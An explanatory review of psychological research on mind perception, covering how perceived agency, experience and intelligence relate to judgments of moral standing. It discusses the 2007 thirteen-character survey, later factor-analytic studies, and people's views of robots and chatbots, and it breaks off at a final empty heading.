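# Mind perception and moral standing: how perceived agency, experience and intelligence affect whom people think it wrong to harm

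## What the research measures and the terms it uses

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities, such as planning or feeling pain, to a being, whether or not the being has them. Psychologists study it with surveys and experiments, in large part because the kind of mind people see in a being may affect whether they think it wrong to harm it. "Having a mind" is too coarse a description for this purpose, because people can attribute some capacities to a being and not others. Most people believe that an infant feels hunger and pain, though it can hardly plan. A chess player credits a chess program with aims and tries to defeat them, but not with feelings. Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, point out that someone bored with a chess computer could take it apart and make a toaster of it without remorse. A frog, like an infant, seems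 to feel more than it plans, but most people give the infant much higher moral standing, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* counts as common sense. Either they think that the infant feels more, or something besides feeling also matters to them.

### The main terms

Psychologists use *agency* to mean the perceived capacity to plan, exercise self-control, remember and think, and *experience* to mean the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure, hunger, fear and joy. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) introduced this pair of terms in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, after a web survey in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time.

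A being has *moral standing* if it counts morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Philosophers often call this moral status, and psychologists call it moral patiency. Smashing a neighbour's chess computer may well be wrong, but it wrongs the neighbour, not the computer. *Moral agency* is the capacity to do right or wrong, and so to deserve praise or blame. It differs from agency. A cat may use agency to plan its approach to a bird, but people don't hold it morally responsible for killing the bird. Infants have standing without moral agency, while adults ordinarily have both. However, Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral typecasting*, proposed that people who see someone as a moral agent see them less as someone who can be wronged.

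In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States to answer the following items, among others, on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal").

| Term | A typical item |
|---|---|
| Agency | "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" |
| Experience | "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?" |
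| Moral standing | "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?" |
| Moral agency | "How morally wrong would it be for this entity to harm a person?" |

Some researchers also measure mind perception as a whole, for example by asking participants to rate how much a robot has a mind of its own.

All such answers reflect the views of the people who give them. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that even self-report and measures of brain activity do not give access to other minds, and that people can differ greatly in the mind they perceive in the same being, and can even contradict the biological evidence. Theriault and Young retell an example from 1997, when Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, was playing IBM's computer Deep Blue. The computer made a bizarre, self-destructive rook move that unsettled Kasparov, and he later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster play in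 its place. In fact, a bug had caused the computer to pick the move at random.

People can also be wrong about moral standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have routinely denied moral status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people. If most survey respondents see nothing wrong with dismantling a robot, that is evidence of what they think, but it doesn't establish whether the robot can feel or deserves protection.

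Philosophers disagree about what moral standing actually rests on. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, names Jeremy Bentham as the classic source for the view that it rests on sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Immanuel Kant based it on rational capacities instead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he held that the ability to set ends by practical reasoning gives a being dignity, and that beings without reason may be used as mere means. Bentham and Kant disagree most sharply about a being that reasons well but feels nothing, which Ali Ladak, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, thinks may be true of future AI systems.

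### Agency and intelligence

In the 2007 survey, "agency" covers seven capacities: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. The term does not mean cleverness here, and the survey's eighteen capacities did not include intelligence, learning or problem solving.

The wording of the items widens the gap. Gray and colleagues defined self-control as restraint over desires, emotions or impulses, so a respondent who thinks a chess program has no desires has good reason to say it has no self-control, however well it plays. They defined emotion recognition as understanding how others feel, which even expert chess does not require. An *intelligence cue* is anything shown or said that makes a being seem smarter, such as a strong game move or a description of its problem solving. Such a cue could raise ratings of thought and planning without changing ratings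 on the other agency items. The agency scale also overlaps with moral agency, because its morality item covered telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. If people hold a being responsible and also rate it high on agency, some of that agreement comes from this overlap.

Other researchers define these terms differently. Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, define agency as complexity of cognition and lifestyle, which is closer to what most people mean by intelligence. Their two-source hypothesis uses agency in this sense, and holds that agency and experience each raise moral standing independently. *Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* (2015), a review of the field, treats "intelligence or autonomy" as a single driver of moral standing, alongside the capacity to suffer and a being's disposition. Ladak and colleagues measure agency by averaging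 just two items, planning and self-control.

Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, came closer to measuring intelligence by name. They had 500 Japanese adults rate seven targets, including a baby, a frog and a supercomputer, on the eighteen capacities and then on 21 pairs of opposed adjectives such as cold–warm and unintelligent–intelligent. They added the adjectives because answers about capacities may reflect what people know rather than their impressions. Someone who meets a humanlike android, for example, may have a strong impression that it is hungry while knowing that machines do not get hungry. The adjective ratings yielded a dimension that they named intelligence, and scores on it correlated closely, though not perfectly, with scores on agency.

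If a study found that perceived planning and self-control have no effect on moral standing, it would not follow that seeming intelligent has none. Likewise, finding that people give more moral standing to a being described as good at solving problems would not show that self-control or memory makes a difference.

### How researchers measure moral standing

The most direct method is to ask people how wrong it would be to harm a being, or how much moral concern it deserves. Gray and colleagues asked a more personal question, which of two characters respondents would find it more painful to harm if they had to harm one. They also described an event that would destroy all traces of both characters and asked respondents which they would save. Other researchers ask participants whether they would sacrifice a robot in a moral dilemma, how near a being is to the centre of their "moral circle", or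 which rights it should have. Studies of meat eating also measure how edible people think an animal is and how guilty they feel about eating it. Experimenters who use physical robots can time how long a participant hesitates before striking a robot or switching it off.

These measures can disagree because each is affected by things other than moral standing. A person might find it painful to crush a child's teddy bear without thinking the bear is wronged, and might calmly step on ants while believing that ants have a little moral standing. Rescue is even harder to interpret, since many people would carry a famous painting out of a fire before a frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring moral status from the strength of the reasons to save a being. Some philosophers hold that death is a far greater loss for an adult human than for a rabbit, so a rescuer could have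 much stronger reason to save the human even if the two had equal status. Wrongness calls for the same caution, since it may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than a stranger's, even though the children have the same status. A participant may also hesitate to harm a robot because it looks expensive or because the experimenter is watching.

The choice of question appears to affect the result. In the 2007 survey, reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with its perceived experience, whereas the wish to save it from destruction also correlated with its perceived agency. A researcher who had asked only about destruction would have reached a different theory. Answers also varied within a survey by Lima and colleagues, summarised by Ladak and colleagues, which asked about eleven rights that AI systems might have. Most people weakly supported protection against cruelty but did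 not support any of the other rights, so the same respondents could appear to grant AI systems a little standing or none, depending on which right they were asked about.

Another problem arises when a measure mixes moral standing with what is supposed to explain it. *What drives female objectification?* measured "patiency" with a single score that combined two items on a woman's capacity for fear and pain with two on how bad the respondent would feel if someone took advantage of her or if the respondent manipulated her. This may suit a study of how appearance affects perception, but the score cannot show whether perceived feeling leads to moral standing, because it already contains both. Treating mind as one quantity creates a similar problem. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* cites a finding that animals with more perceived mind seem less edible and cause more guilt in those who eat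 them. The underlying ratings did not separate agency from experience, so the guilt could come from either.

### Correlation, factor analysis, experiments and mediation

A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from 1, where both rise together in a perfect straight line, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to −1, where one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the two have in common. Takahashi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between agency and their intelligence dimension. Its square is 0.56, so about 44% of the variation in each is not shared with the other.

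Gray and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between perceived experience and reluctance to harm by comparing average scores for thirteen characters, not individual respondents' answers. With only thirteen data points, one or two unusual characters can change the correlation considerably. A correlation also doesn't establish causation. An infant differs from a frog in species, looks and familiarity as well as in apparent feeling, and any of these might make people less willing to hurt the infant.

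Factor analysis begins from many correlations at once. Eighteen capacities form 153 pairs, too many to take in by eye, and the method searches for a few underlying dimensions that would account for most of the pattern. If the beings that score high on hunger also score high on fear and pain, but may score high or low on self-control, then hunger, fear and pain belong together on one dimension and self-control on another. An item's *loading* on a dimension is, roughly, its correlation with that dimension. (Many of the studies use a close relative, principal component analysis, which serves the same purpose here.)

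Researchers decide how many dimensions to keep and what to name them. They often use a rule of thumb that discards any dimension accounting for less variation than a single item would. In the first experiment of *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants rated a robot on the 2007 capacities, and the analysis gave three factors: experience, agency, and a mixture of emotion understanding and morality. When the researchers then set the number of factors to two, the result was agency and experience. In the data of Takahashi and colleagues, the pair unintelligent–intelligent had a lower loading on the dimension they named intelligence (0.49) than on the one they named emotion (0.63). Being ethical and being rational had slightly higher loadings on the intelligence dimension than being intelligent did.

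Researchers test for cause and effect with a *randomised manipulation*. They change one thing, such as a sentence about whether a robot feels pain, and randomly assign participants to read one version or another. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their moral judgements is due to the change. In a *vignette experiment*, participants judge a written description with one feature varied in this way. A *conjoint experiment* varies many features at once and asks participants to choose between the resulting profiles, so the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used a conjoint experiment with 1,163 participants to compare how much different features of AI systems matter for moral consideration. Even with randomisation,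 a manipulation may change more than the researcher intended. For example, participants who read that a robot is highly intelligent may infer that it can also suffer.

A *mediation analysis* estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, Ladak and colleagues cite the claim that people see social robots as more capable of feeling than economic robots, and in turn grant them more moral standing. Suppose that a description of a robot's emotional expressions raises its moral standing by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and raises its perceived experience by 10 points. Suppose also that, among people who read the same description, each extra point of perceived experience goes with 0.4 points more standing. Then 10 × 0.4 = 4 of the 6 points pass through perceived experience, and the other 2 come through some other route.

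The figure of 0.4 is the weak point because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions but not the participants' beliefs about what the robot feels. Participants who simply liked the robot may have both credited it with more feeling and objected more to harming it. Or people may have first decided that the robot should not be hurt and then attributed feelings to it to match. The calculation would give 4 points in either case.

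## The 2007 survey of thirteen characters

The claim that people give moral standing to whatever they think can feel goes back largely to a one-page paper that Gray and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2007. The paper summarised 2,399 completed web surveys as two factors, experience and agency, and a few correlations. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) write in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that the distinction between experience and agency came to define research on mind perception over the next decade.

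### How the survey worked

*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) gives the wording of every question and the description of every character. Visitors to the survey's website saw photographs and short descriptions of twelve characters: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God and a robot called Kismet. The thirteenth character was the respondent.

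Each visitor then chose one of 24 surveys. Eighteen were about a mental capacity, such as hunger or memory, and six asked for a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Someone who chose the pain survey saw the characters two at a time and marked on a five-point scale which was more capable of feeling pain, with the midpoint meaning "both equally". The respondent answered the same question about all 78 possible pairs of the thirteen characters.

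The 2,399 surveys, an average of about 100 per question, came from 2,040 people, because some people took more than one. Bower, in *Two dimensions of mind perception*, mistakes the number of surveys for the number of people. Respondents found the surveys through links on the sites of other psychology research groups and through online lists of studies. Their average age was 30; 64% were women, 78% were white and 70% were Christian.

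### From ratings to two factors

For each question, the researchers averaged the answers to get one score per character. The eighteen capacity surveys gave a table with a row for each of the thirteen characters and a column for each capacity. The researchers correlated each pair of columns and ran a principal component analysis on the correlations.

The analysis treats each capacity as having a variance of 1, so the 18 capacities have a total variance of 18. A component's *eigenvalue* is the amount of that variance it accounts for. The first component had an eigenvalue of 15.85, or 88% of the total, and the second had 1.46, or 8%. No other component exceeded the usual cut-off of 1, so the researchers kept two.

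They then applied a *varimax rotation*, which turns the two axes, keeping them at right angles, until each capacity loads as strongly as possible on one axis and as weakly as possible on the other. They named the rotated axes experience and agency.

| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Fear | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Pleasure | 0.85 | 0.51 |
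| Rage | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Desire | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Personality | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Pride | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Embarrassment | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Joy | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Morality | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Memory | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Communication | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Hunger, fear and pain clearly belong to experience, and self-control, morality and memory to agency, but many capacities load heavily on both. Consciousness loads only 0.02 higher on experience than on agency, and thought only 0.05 higher on agency than on experience. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) makes this objection and adds that the capacities with the highest agency loadings are a mixed group, since memory, morality and emotion recognition have less to do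 with acting than planning and self-control do. Thought is probably the closest of the eighteen capacities to intelligence, and because it loads almost equally on both dimensions, a character's agency score is a poor guide to how intelligent people thought it was.

The figures of 88% and 8% have misled readers because they describe the components before rotation, but Gray and colleagues attached them to experience and agency by name. Econlib (2017) accordingly put agency in "a remote second" place, and Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, cite the survey as evidence that experience often accounts for more of the variance in perceived mind. A rotated factor's share of the variance is the sum of its squared loadings divided by 18. That sum is 8.73 for experience and 8.57 for agency, so each accounts for about 48%.

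The unrotated components can be worked out from the table. The first was close to an overall score for having a mind. Thought and consciousness loaded nearly 1 on it, and even hunger and self-control loaded about 0.8. The second component contrasted hunger, fear and pain with self-control, morality and memory. So the main pattern in the data was that characters who scored high on one capacity tended to score high on all the others. The case for two dimensions depends on the second component, which explained 8% of the variance. Later researchers have argued for one dimension or for three.

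Weisman and colleagues gave the eighteen capacity surveys to 248 American adults, using the same characters with shorter descriptions, and found two dimensions similar to the original two. After rotation, these accounted for 42% and 39% of the variance. They contrast this with the original 88% and 8%, but the 2007 loadings also imply a nearly even split. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from the experience side to the agency side. The replication left out the six personal judgments, so it did not test the link between perceived mind and moral standing.

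### Where Kismet and the other characters fell

The researchers gave each character a score on each factor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary adults scored high on both. The baby and the dog scored high on experience and low on agency, and according to Li's *How do we know who has a mind?*, the dog ranked close to humans on experience. God scored high on agency and low on experience. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state scored low on agency and around 0.5 on experience. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), these middling scores suggest that people disagree about whether such beings can feel, but an average of 0.5 could also mean that respondents were all unsure.

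Kismet was an MIT robot with what Endeavors' *Welcome to the Mind Club* called "the emotional capacity of a young child". Respondents read that it belonged to a new class of "sociable" robots, picked up social signals by sight and sound, and answered with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and "vocal babbles". They still rated it almost 0 on experience, level with God and below the dead woman. Weisman and colleagues describe its position on agency as "middling".

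The survey doesn't establish that most people think the robot isn't conscious at all, although Econlib read the score that way. Respondents only compared characters with each other, and the rescaling gave 0 to whichever came lowest, so one character would have scored 0 even if respondents thought all thirteen had rich emotional lives. Consciousness also loaded on agency almost as much as on experience. The comparison with the dead woman isn't straightforward either. Respondents, who were mostly Christian, were asked to draw on their own beliefs about people who have died, and many may have had an afterlife in mind.

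The Econlib post was part of a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over how people would see a computer emulation of a human brain. Hanson argued that Kismet scored low because people thought it lacked particular capacities, such as pain, pleasure and desire, and that a machine more articulate than most humans could soon convince them it had these. The post's author was willing to bet that such an emulation would score below 0.6 on experience. The survey can't settle the dispute because its only machine, Kismet, babbled instead of talking.

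Republicans also rated Kismet lower on agency than Democrats did. However, Gray and colleagues made 234 such comparisons between groups of respondents and found 23 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about 12 at the usual 5% threshold, so any one of these differences could easily be due to chance.

### The moral questions

Two of the six personal judgments correlated differently with the factors. In one, participants judged which of two characters it would be more painful to harm. In the other, they judged which would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. The researchers correlated the thirteen characters' average ratings on each question with their scores on each factor.

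| Judgment | Factor | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More painful to harm | Experience | 0.85 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| More painful to harm | Agency | 0.26 | −0.34 to 0.71 |
| Deserves more punishment | Experience | 0.22 | −0.38 to 0.69 |
| Deserves more punishment | Agency | 0.82 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to moral agency and so to responsibility, while experience is linked to moral patiency "and hence to rights and privileges". For the other four judgments, respondents chose which character they liked more, would save from destruction, would make happy and thought more likely to have a soul. These judgments correlated with both factors, at between 0.38 and 0.72.

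The intervals in the table are calculated from the correlations and the number of characters, and are not in the original paper. The standard method converts a correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1 / √(*n* − 3). With 13 characters, that is 1 / √10 = 0.316, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.316 = 0.62 either side of *z*. A correlation of 0.26 gives a *z* of 0.27 and an interval from −0.35 to 0.89, which converts back to correlations from −0.34 to 0.71. The method assumes a random sample of characters, but the researchers chose theirs by hand, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

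Even with only thirteen characters, the link between experience and reluctance to harm is clearly positive. The link with agency could be absent or nearly as strong as the link with experience. Surveying more people would not have helped much, because it would have made the characters' average ratings more precise without adding more characters.

Gray and colleagues found that reluctance to harm was more strongly linked with experience than with agency, but the difference was only just significant (*z* = 2.10, where the threshold is 1.96). For punishment they report *z* = 2.86, although the published correlations give only about 2.0. These tests support the claim that experience matters more than agency for reluctance to harm, but not the stronger claim that agency doesn't matter. Thirteen characters are too few to distinguish agency's correlation of 0.26 from 0.38, the lowest correlation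 that the researchers counted as evidence of a link with both factors.

### Thought and reluctance to harm

The 0.26 is the correlation between reluctance to harm a character and its score on the agency factor, not how well it seemed to think or plan. The rotation makes the two factors uncorrelated across the thirteen characters, so the agency factor leaves out the part of thought and planning that goes along with feeling, which was large in these data.

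The published figures can be used to estimate how strongly a single capacity correlates with the harm judgments. Since the factors are uncorrelated, one can multiply the capacity's loading on each factor by that factor's correlation with the harm judgments and add the results. For thought this gives 0.68 × 0.85 + 0.73 × 0.26 = 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.68 for planning, 0.41 for self-control and 0.86 for pain. These values are approximate because the two factors don't capture everything about a capacity or about the harm judgments. So respondents were more reluctant to harm characters that seemed better at thinking, and this relation was almost as strong as the one with pain.

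That doesn't show that people care about thought for its own sake, because most of the good thinkers on the list were human beings who also feel, and their feeling could explain the whole result. Separating the two would have taken several characters that think well and feel little, and the survey had only God and, less clearly, Kismet. God is a poor test case, because a respondent might find it painless to harm God if she believes that nobody can. The respondent, who was also on the list, is an awkward case too, since harming oneself is literally painful. The researchers later repeated the survey with Google added, which Gray and Wegner cite as unpublished data.

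### What the harm question measures

Three of the six judgments concern how the respondent would treat a character: harming it, saving it and making it happy. Only the answers about harm followed experience alone. The happiness question is especially hard to set aside because *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) describes moral patients as beings that can benefit from good or suffer from evil, and making a character happy is surely a way of benefiting it. If the happiness question measures moral standing as well as the harm question does, the survey fits Sytsma and Machery's two-source hypothesis better than the view that standing follows experience.

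Harm is arguably the central case, and answers about rescue and gifts may also depend on other things, such as how much a character has to lose or whether it deserves a treat. But the harm question is complicated too, because it is about the respondent's distress, not whether the act is wrong. None of the 24 questions mentions rights, yet Gray, Young and Waytz write in their 2012 article that participants assessed whether the characters "deserved moral rights".

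### Causes and respondents

Gray and colleagues did not manipulate anything, so the correlation of 0.85 could arise because people attribute feelings to the characters they already want to protect. Largely different people answered the pain survey and the harm survey, so individual preferences, such as a dog lover's fondness for dogs, are unlikely to explain the correlation. But a fondness that nearly everyone shares, such as the fondness for babies, could still have influenced both sets of answers.

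The averages also cannot show whether people who think frogs feel more pain are more reluctant to hurt one. The correlation is between characters' averages, so it could be high even if people who disagreed about a frog's feelings were equally willing to harm it.

Respondents chose to follow a link to a psychology survey and then chose which question to answer. The researchers found no consistent demographic pattern in who picked which survey, but that doesn't show the volunteers were typical of any population. Religion probably matters most here, because people who believed more strongly in an afterlife rated God higher on agency and the adults, the children, the dog and the chimpanzee lower. A more secular sample might well have rated God lower on agency, and with so few characters, that change alone could alter the correlation between agency and reluctance to harm.

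## Later rating studies on how many dimensions there are

In the 2007 survey, the researchers averaged everyone's answers about each capacity before looking for dimensions, which can hide how individuals connect one capacity with another. Suppose one person thinks a robot can feel joy but not pain, and another thinks it can feel pain but not joy. Neither believes that joy and pain go together, yet the robot's average scores for the two are equal. If this happened with every character, joy and pain would correlate perfectly across characters. The 2007 analysis could not detect this because the researchers never compared a person's answers about joy with that person's answers about pain.

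The choice of characters also affects how many dimensions a study finds. A baby, a frog and a dog seem to feel a lot and plan little, while God seems to plan but not feel hunger. If a study includes characters like these, their average ratings will differ along at least two dimensions, however people connect the capacities in their own minds. Weisman and colleagues therefore argue that experience and agency may describe how people compare different beings rather than how they divide up mental life.

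They checked whether the short list of capacities was responsible by repeating the 2007 procedure with 40 capacities instead of 18. Ratings from 549 American participants again produced two dimensions close to agency and experience.

### Body, heart and mind

For their main studies, Weisman and colleagues reversed the task. Each participant rated one being, or two in one of the studies, on all 40 capacities, from 0 ("Not at all capable") to 6 ("Highly capable"). In the first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what they can do. The researchers repeated that study with another 406 people. In the other two studies, 400 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and 431 people each rated one of 21 entities ranging from a stapler to an adult human. Weisman told Inverse's *Sunday Scaries* that the logic was to ask, if people say a robot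 can feel happy, "what else do they think robots can do?"

All four studies gave three factors, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. The table shows some loadings from the first study and the study of 21 entities.

| Capacity | Beetle or robot: body | Heart | Mind | 21 entities: body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Fear | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
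| Happiness | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Love | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Guilt | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Having thoughts | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Reasoning | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Remembering | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Doing computations | −0.73 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

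The names of the factors describe them only loosely. Fear is an emotion, but it loads with pain on the body factor, and so do happiness and love when participants rate a wide range of beings. Guilt, pride and embarrassment stay on the heart factor, along with telling right from wrong. The two factors therefore separate pain, hunger and fear from the more social and moral emotions, rather than sensation from emotion. Thinking doesn't clearly belong to the mind factor either. Having thoughts loads less on mind than on body or heart, and reasoning is divided between heart and mind. The capacities that load most clearly on mind are remembering, seeing, hearing and pursuing a goal.

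The loading of −0.73 for computation in the beetle and robot studies probably arises because people think that robots compute and beetles don't. If so, the body factor partly reflects the difference between an animal and a machine. This is a problem because Weisman and colleagues wanted to avoid that kind of difference between characters. When they analysed the beetle and the robot separately, the most reliable division was between emotion and perception. However, they consider the separate analyses flawed, since each can only detect capacities that people disagree about for that being.

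Participants thought robots were quite capable of seeing and sensing temperatures, but not of having free will or telling right from wrong. If seeing counts as experience and moral judgment as agency, "low experience, middling agency" poorly summarizes what people think about robots.

In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the three factors to score the language models behind chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.68 for mind, 2.63 for heart and 1.66 for body. They assigned most capacities to factors using the loadings from the 21-entity study, so a participant's belief that a chatbot has thoughts counts towards its body score.

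### Malle's three to five dimensions

Malle also had each participant rate one being on many capacities. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a rabbit, a large company and "the most advanced robot in 2050", on 28 capacities. In the second, 415 people recruited online each rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities. He chose the number of dimensions by *parallel analysis*, which shuffles the ratings hundreds of times to remove any real correlations and keeps only the components that are larger than those in the shuffled data. This gave three dimensions in both studies.

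Malle called the three dimensions Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. Pain, hunger, anger and joy fall under Affect. Thinking is split between the other two, with deliberating and choosing under Moral and Mental Regulation, and knowing and remembering under Reality Interaction. When Malle allowed the dimensions in the first study to correlate, the last two correlated at 0.42 with each other but at only about 0.2 with Affect. One would expect this if the old agency dimension had split in two while experience stayed mostly whole.

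Malle matches his three dimensions to body, heart and mind, but he objects to the name "body" because nearly half of the capacities that load highly on that dimension are basic emotions. The loadings for fear and happiness support his objection. The two sets of studies differ more in what they call the dimensions than in which capacities they group together.

Malle found five dimensions when he asked 159 people which capacities they would *like* a home or military robot to have. Affect split into negative states, such as anger, stress and pain, and positive ones, such as happiness and gratitude. Moral cognition also separated from social cognition. Parallel analysis again indicated three dimensions, but Malle couldn't interpret that solution. Affect may have split only because people would welcome a grateful robot but not one in pain. That preference is little evidence of whether they think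 a robot that can feel gratitude can also feel pain. The paper reports how the capacities group together but not the robots' average scores.

### The argument for one dimension

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue that people see minds along a single scale from no mind to a highly developed one. Across four studies, 270 psychology students rated 40 or 43 entities on six to nine capacities, and every student rated every entity on every capacity. The researchers averaged the ratings over participants and ran a principal component analysis. One component accounted for 80% to 85% of the variance. They also applied nine methods for deciding how many components to keep to 500 resampled versions of the data. In two studies all nine methods indicated one dimension, and in each of the other two, eight of the nine did.

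Adult humans came at the top of the scale, and Siri and Google came near the bottom, along with viruses and bacteria. The list did not include a robot. Where the researchers included pain, it lies on the same dimension as memory and self-control.

The 2007 data would also have given one dimension under at least one of the nine methods. In the *broken-stick* method, a stick is broken at random into as many pieces as there are capacities, and the pieces are ranked by length. A component is kept only if its share of the variance exceeds the expected length of the piece with the same rank, as a share of the stick. With 18 capacities, the second-longest piece averages (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/18) / 18, or about 14% of the stick. The second component in 2007 accounted for 8% of the variance, so it would have been discarded. The reverse is harder to show, but a component with 8% of the variance among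 six capacities has an eigenvalue of 0.48, below the cut-off of 1 used in 2007. Much of the dispute over whether there are one or two dimensions is therefore about how large a second dimension must be to count.

A small dimension can still matter. The United Nations ranks just below a cockroach on the single scale, but presumably for different reasons, since people can think that the United Nations makes plans without thinking that it gets hungry. Tzelios and colleagues did include several such entities, among them a court, a university, the Red Cross and God, and one component still dominated. But like Gray and colleagues in 2007, they averaged over participants, so both results describe differences between entities. They also acknowledge that a longer list of capacities might reveal more dimensions, and cite research by Callahan and colleagues in which ratings of 36 animals on 40 capacities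 gave two factors, one with guilt and shame, the other with intelligence and problem solving.

### The case for keeping two dimensions

*A question of perspective* (Bögemann, Harris and Nestler, 2025) directly tested why studies find different numbers of dimensions. It separated differences between the beings rated (a dog gets higher pain ratings than a robot) from differences between the people rating them (one person credits robots with more feeling than another does). In two samples, of 157 and 150 people, the differences between beings gave two dimensions resembling agency and experience, while the differences between people gave three resembling body, heart and mind.

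Both patterns appeared within the same samples, so neither is simply a mistake. Researchers have reason to use the two-dimensional model to study why people protect dogs more than robots, but they may need the three-dimensional one to study why some people object to harming a robot and others don't. Bögemann and colleagues also found that the three dimensions were related to people's demographics, personality and spiritual beliefs, and depended on which beings people were rating.

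Experiments also support two dimensions. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) compared *effectance motivation*, the desire to understand and predict others, with the desire to affiliate with them. Effectance motivation made people attend more to a group's capacities for planning and thinking than to its capacities for feeling. The experiments used hypothetical groups, then China and Iran, and in the last two experiments the motive also affected American participants' moral judgments. If people tracked only an overall amount of mind, it would be hard to explain why a motive makes them attend more to one kind of capacity.

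*The Minds of God(s) and Humans* describes an earlier finding that is even harder to fit on one scale. Drawing attention to the body of a person in a photograph raised ratings of that person's experience and lowered ratings of their agency. People also attributed less experience to someone they were evaluating for intelligence and efficiency than to someone they were evaluating for attractiveness. This is relevant to how people judge an AI that seems intelligent, though the finding concerns how they judge other humans. Neither set of experiments rules out a third dimension, since both compare only two kinds of capacity.

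### Other cultures and children

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans and students. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* found agency and experience again in two North American samples, but three factors in Fiji. Weisman later led a larger comparison of 711 adults and 693 children aged six to twelve in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. According to Inverse, the researchers chose the five sites to cover a range of religious traditions and ideas about the mind. Participants answered questions such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love.

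In all five places, both adults and children separated bodily sensations from cognitive abilities. Emotions and social abilities formed a third group in some samples, but in others they were grouped with bodily sensations or cognitive abilities. Tzelios and colleagues note that the three-dimensional solution held better in the United States than elsewhere. Psychologists who assign both pain and love to "experience" may be relying on a distinction that other cultures draw differently.

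American children have the concepts of body, heart and mind by the ages of seven to nine, according to Weisman, Dweck and Markman. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* examined how American adults judge the development of mental life in infants and children. Their judgements again separated bodily sensation from cognition and control, but divided feelings into social connection, which includes love and humour, and negative affect, which includes distress and frustration. This division would matter for moral standing if people are more concerned about distress than about missing out on humour.

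Other cross-cultural work covers people's beliefs about when mental capacities develop or who has them. In a six-country study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow*, participants believed that perception develops earlier than reflection and evaluation. In *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness*, 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults judged whether animals think and feel. Across cultures, people tended to reserve humanlike thoughts for humans, but they varied more in whether they attributed humanlike feelings to animals. If moral standing depends on perceived feeling, cultures could differ in how much standing they give animals because of that variation.

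### What the number means for moral standing

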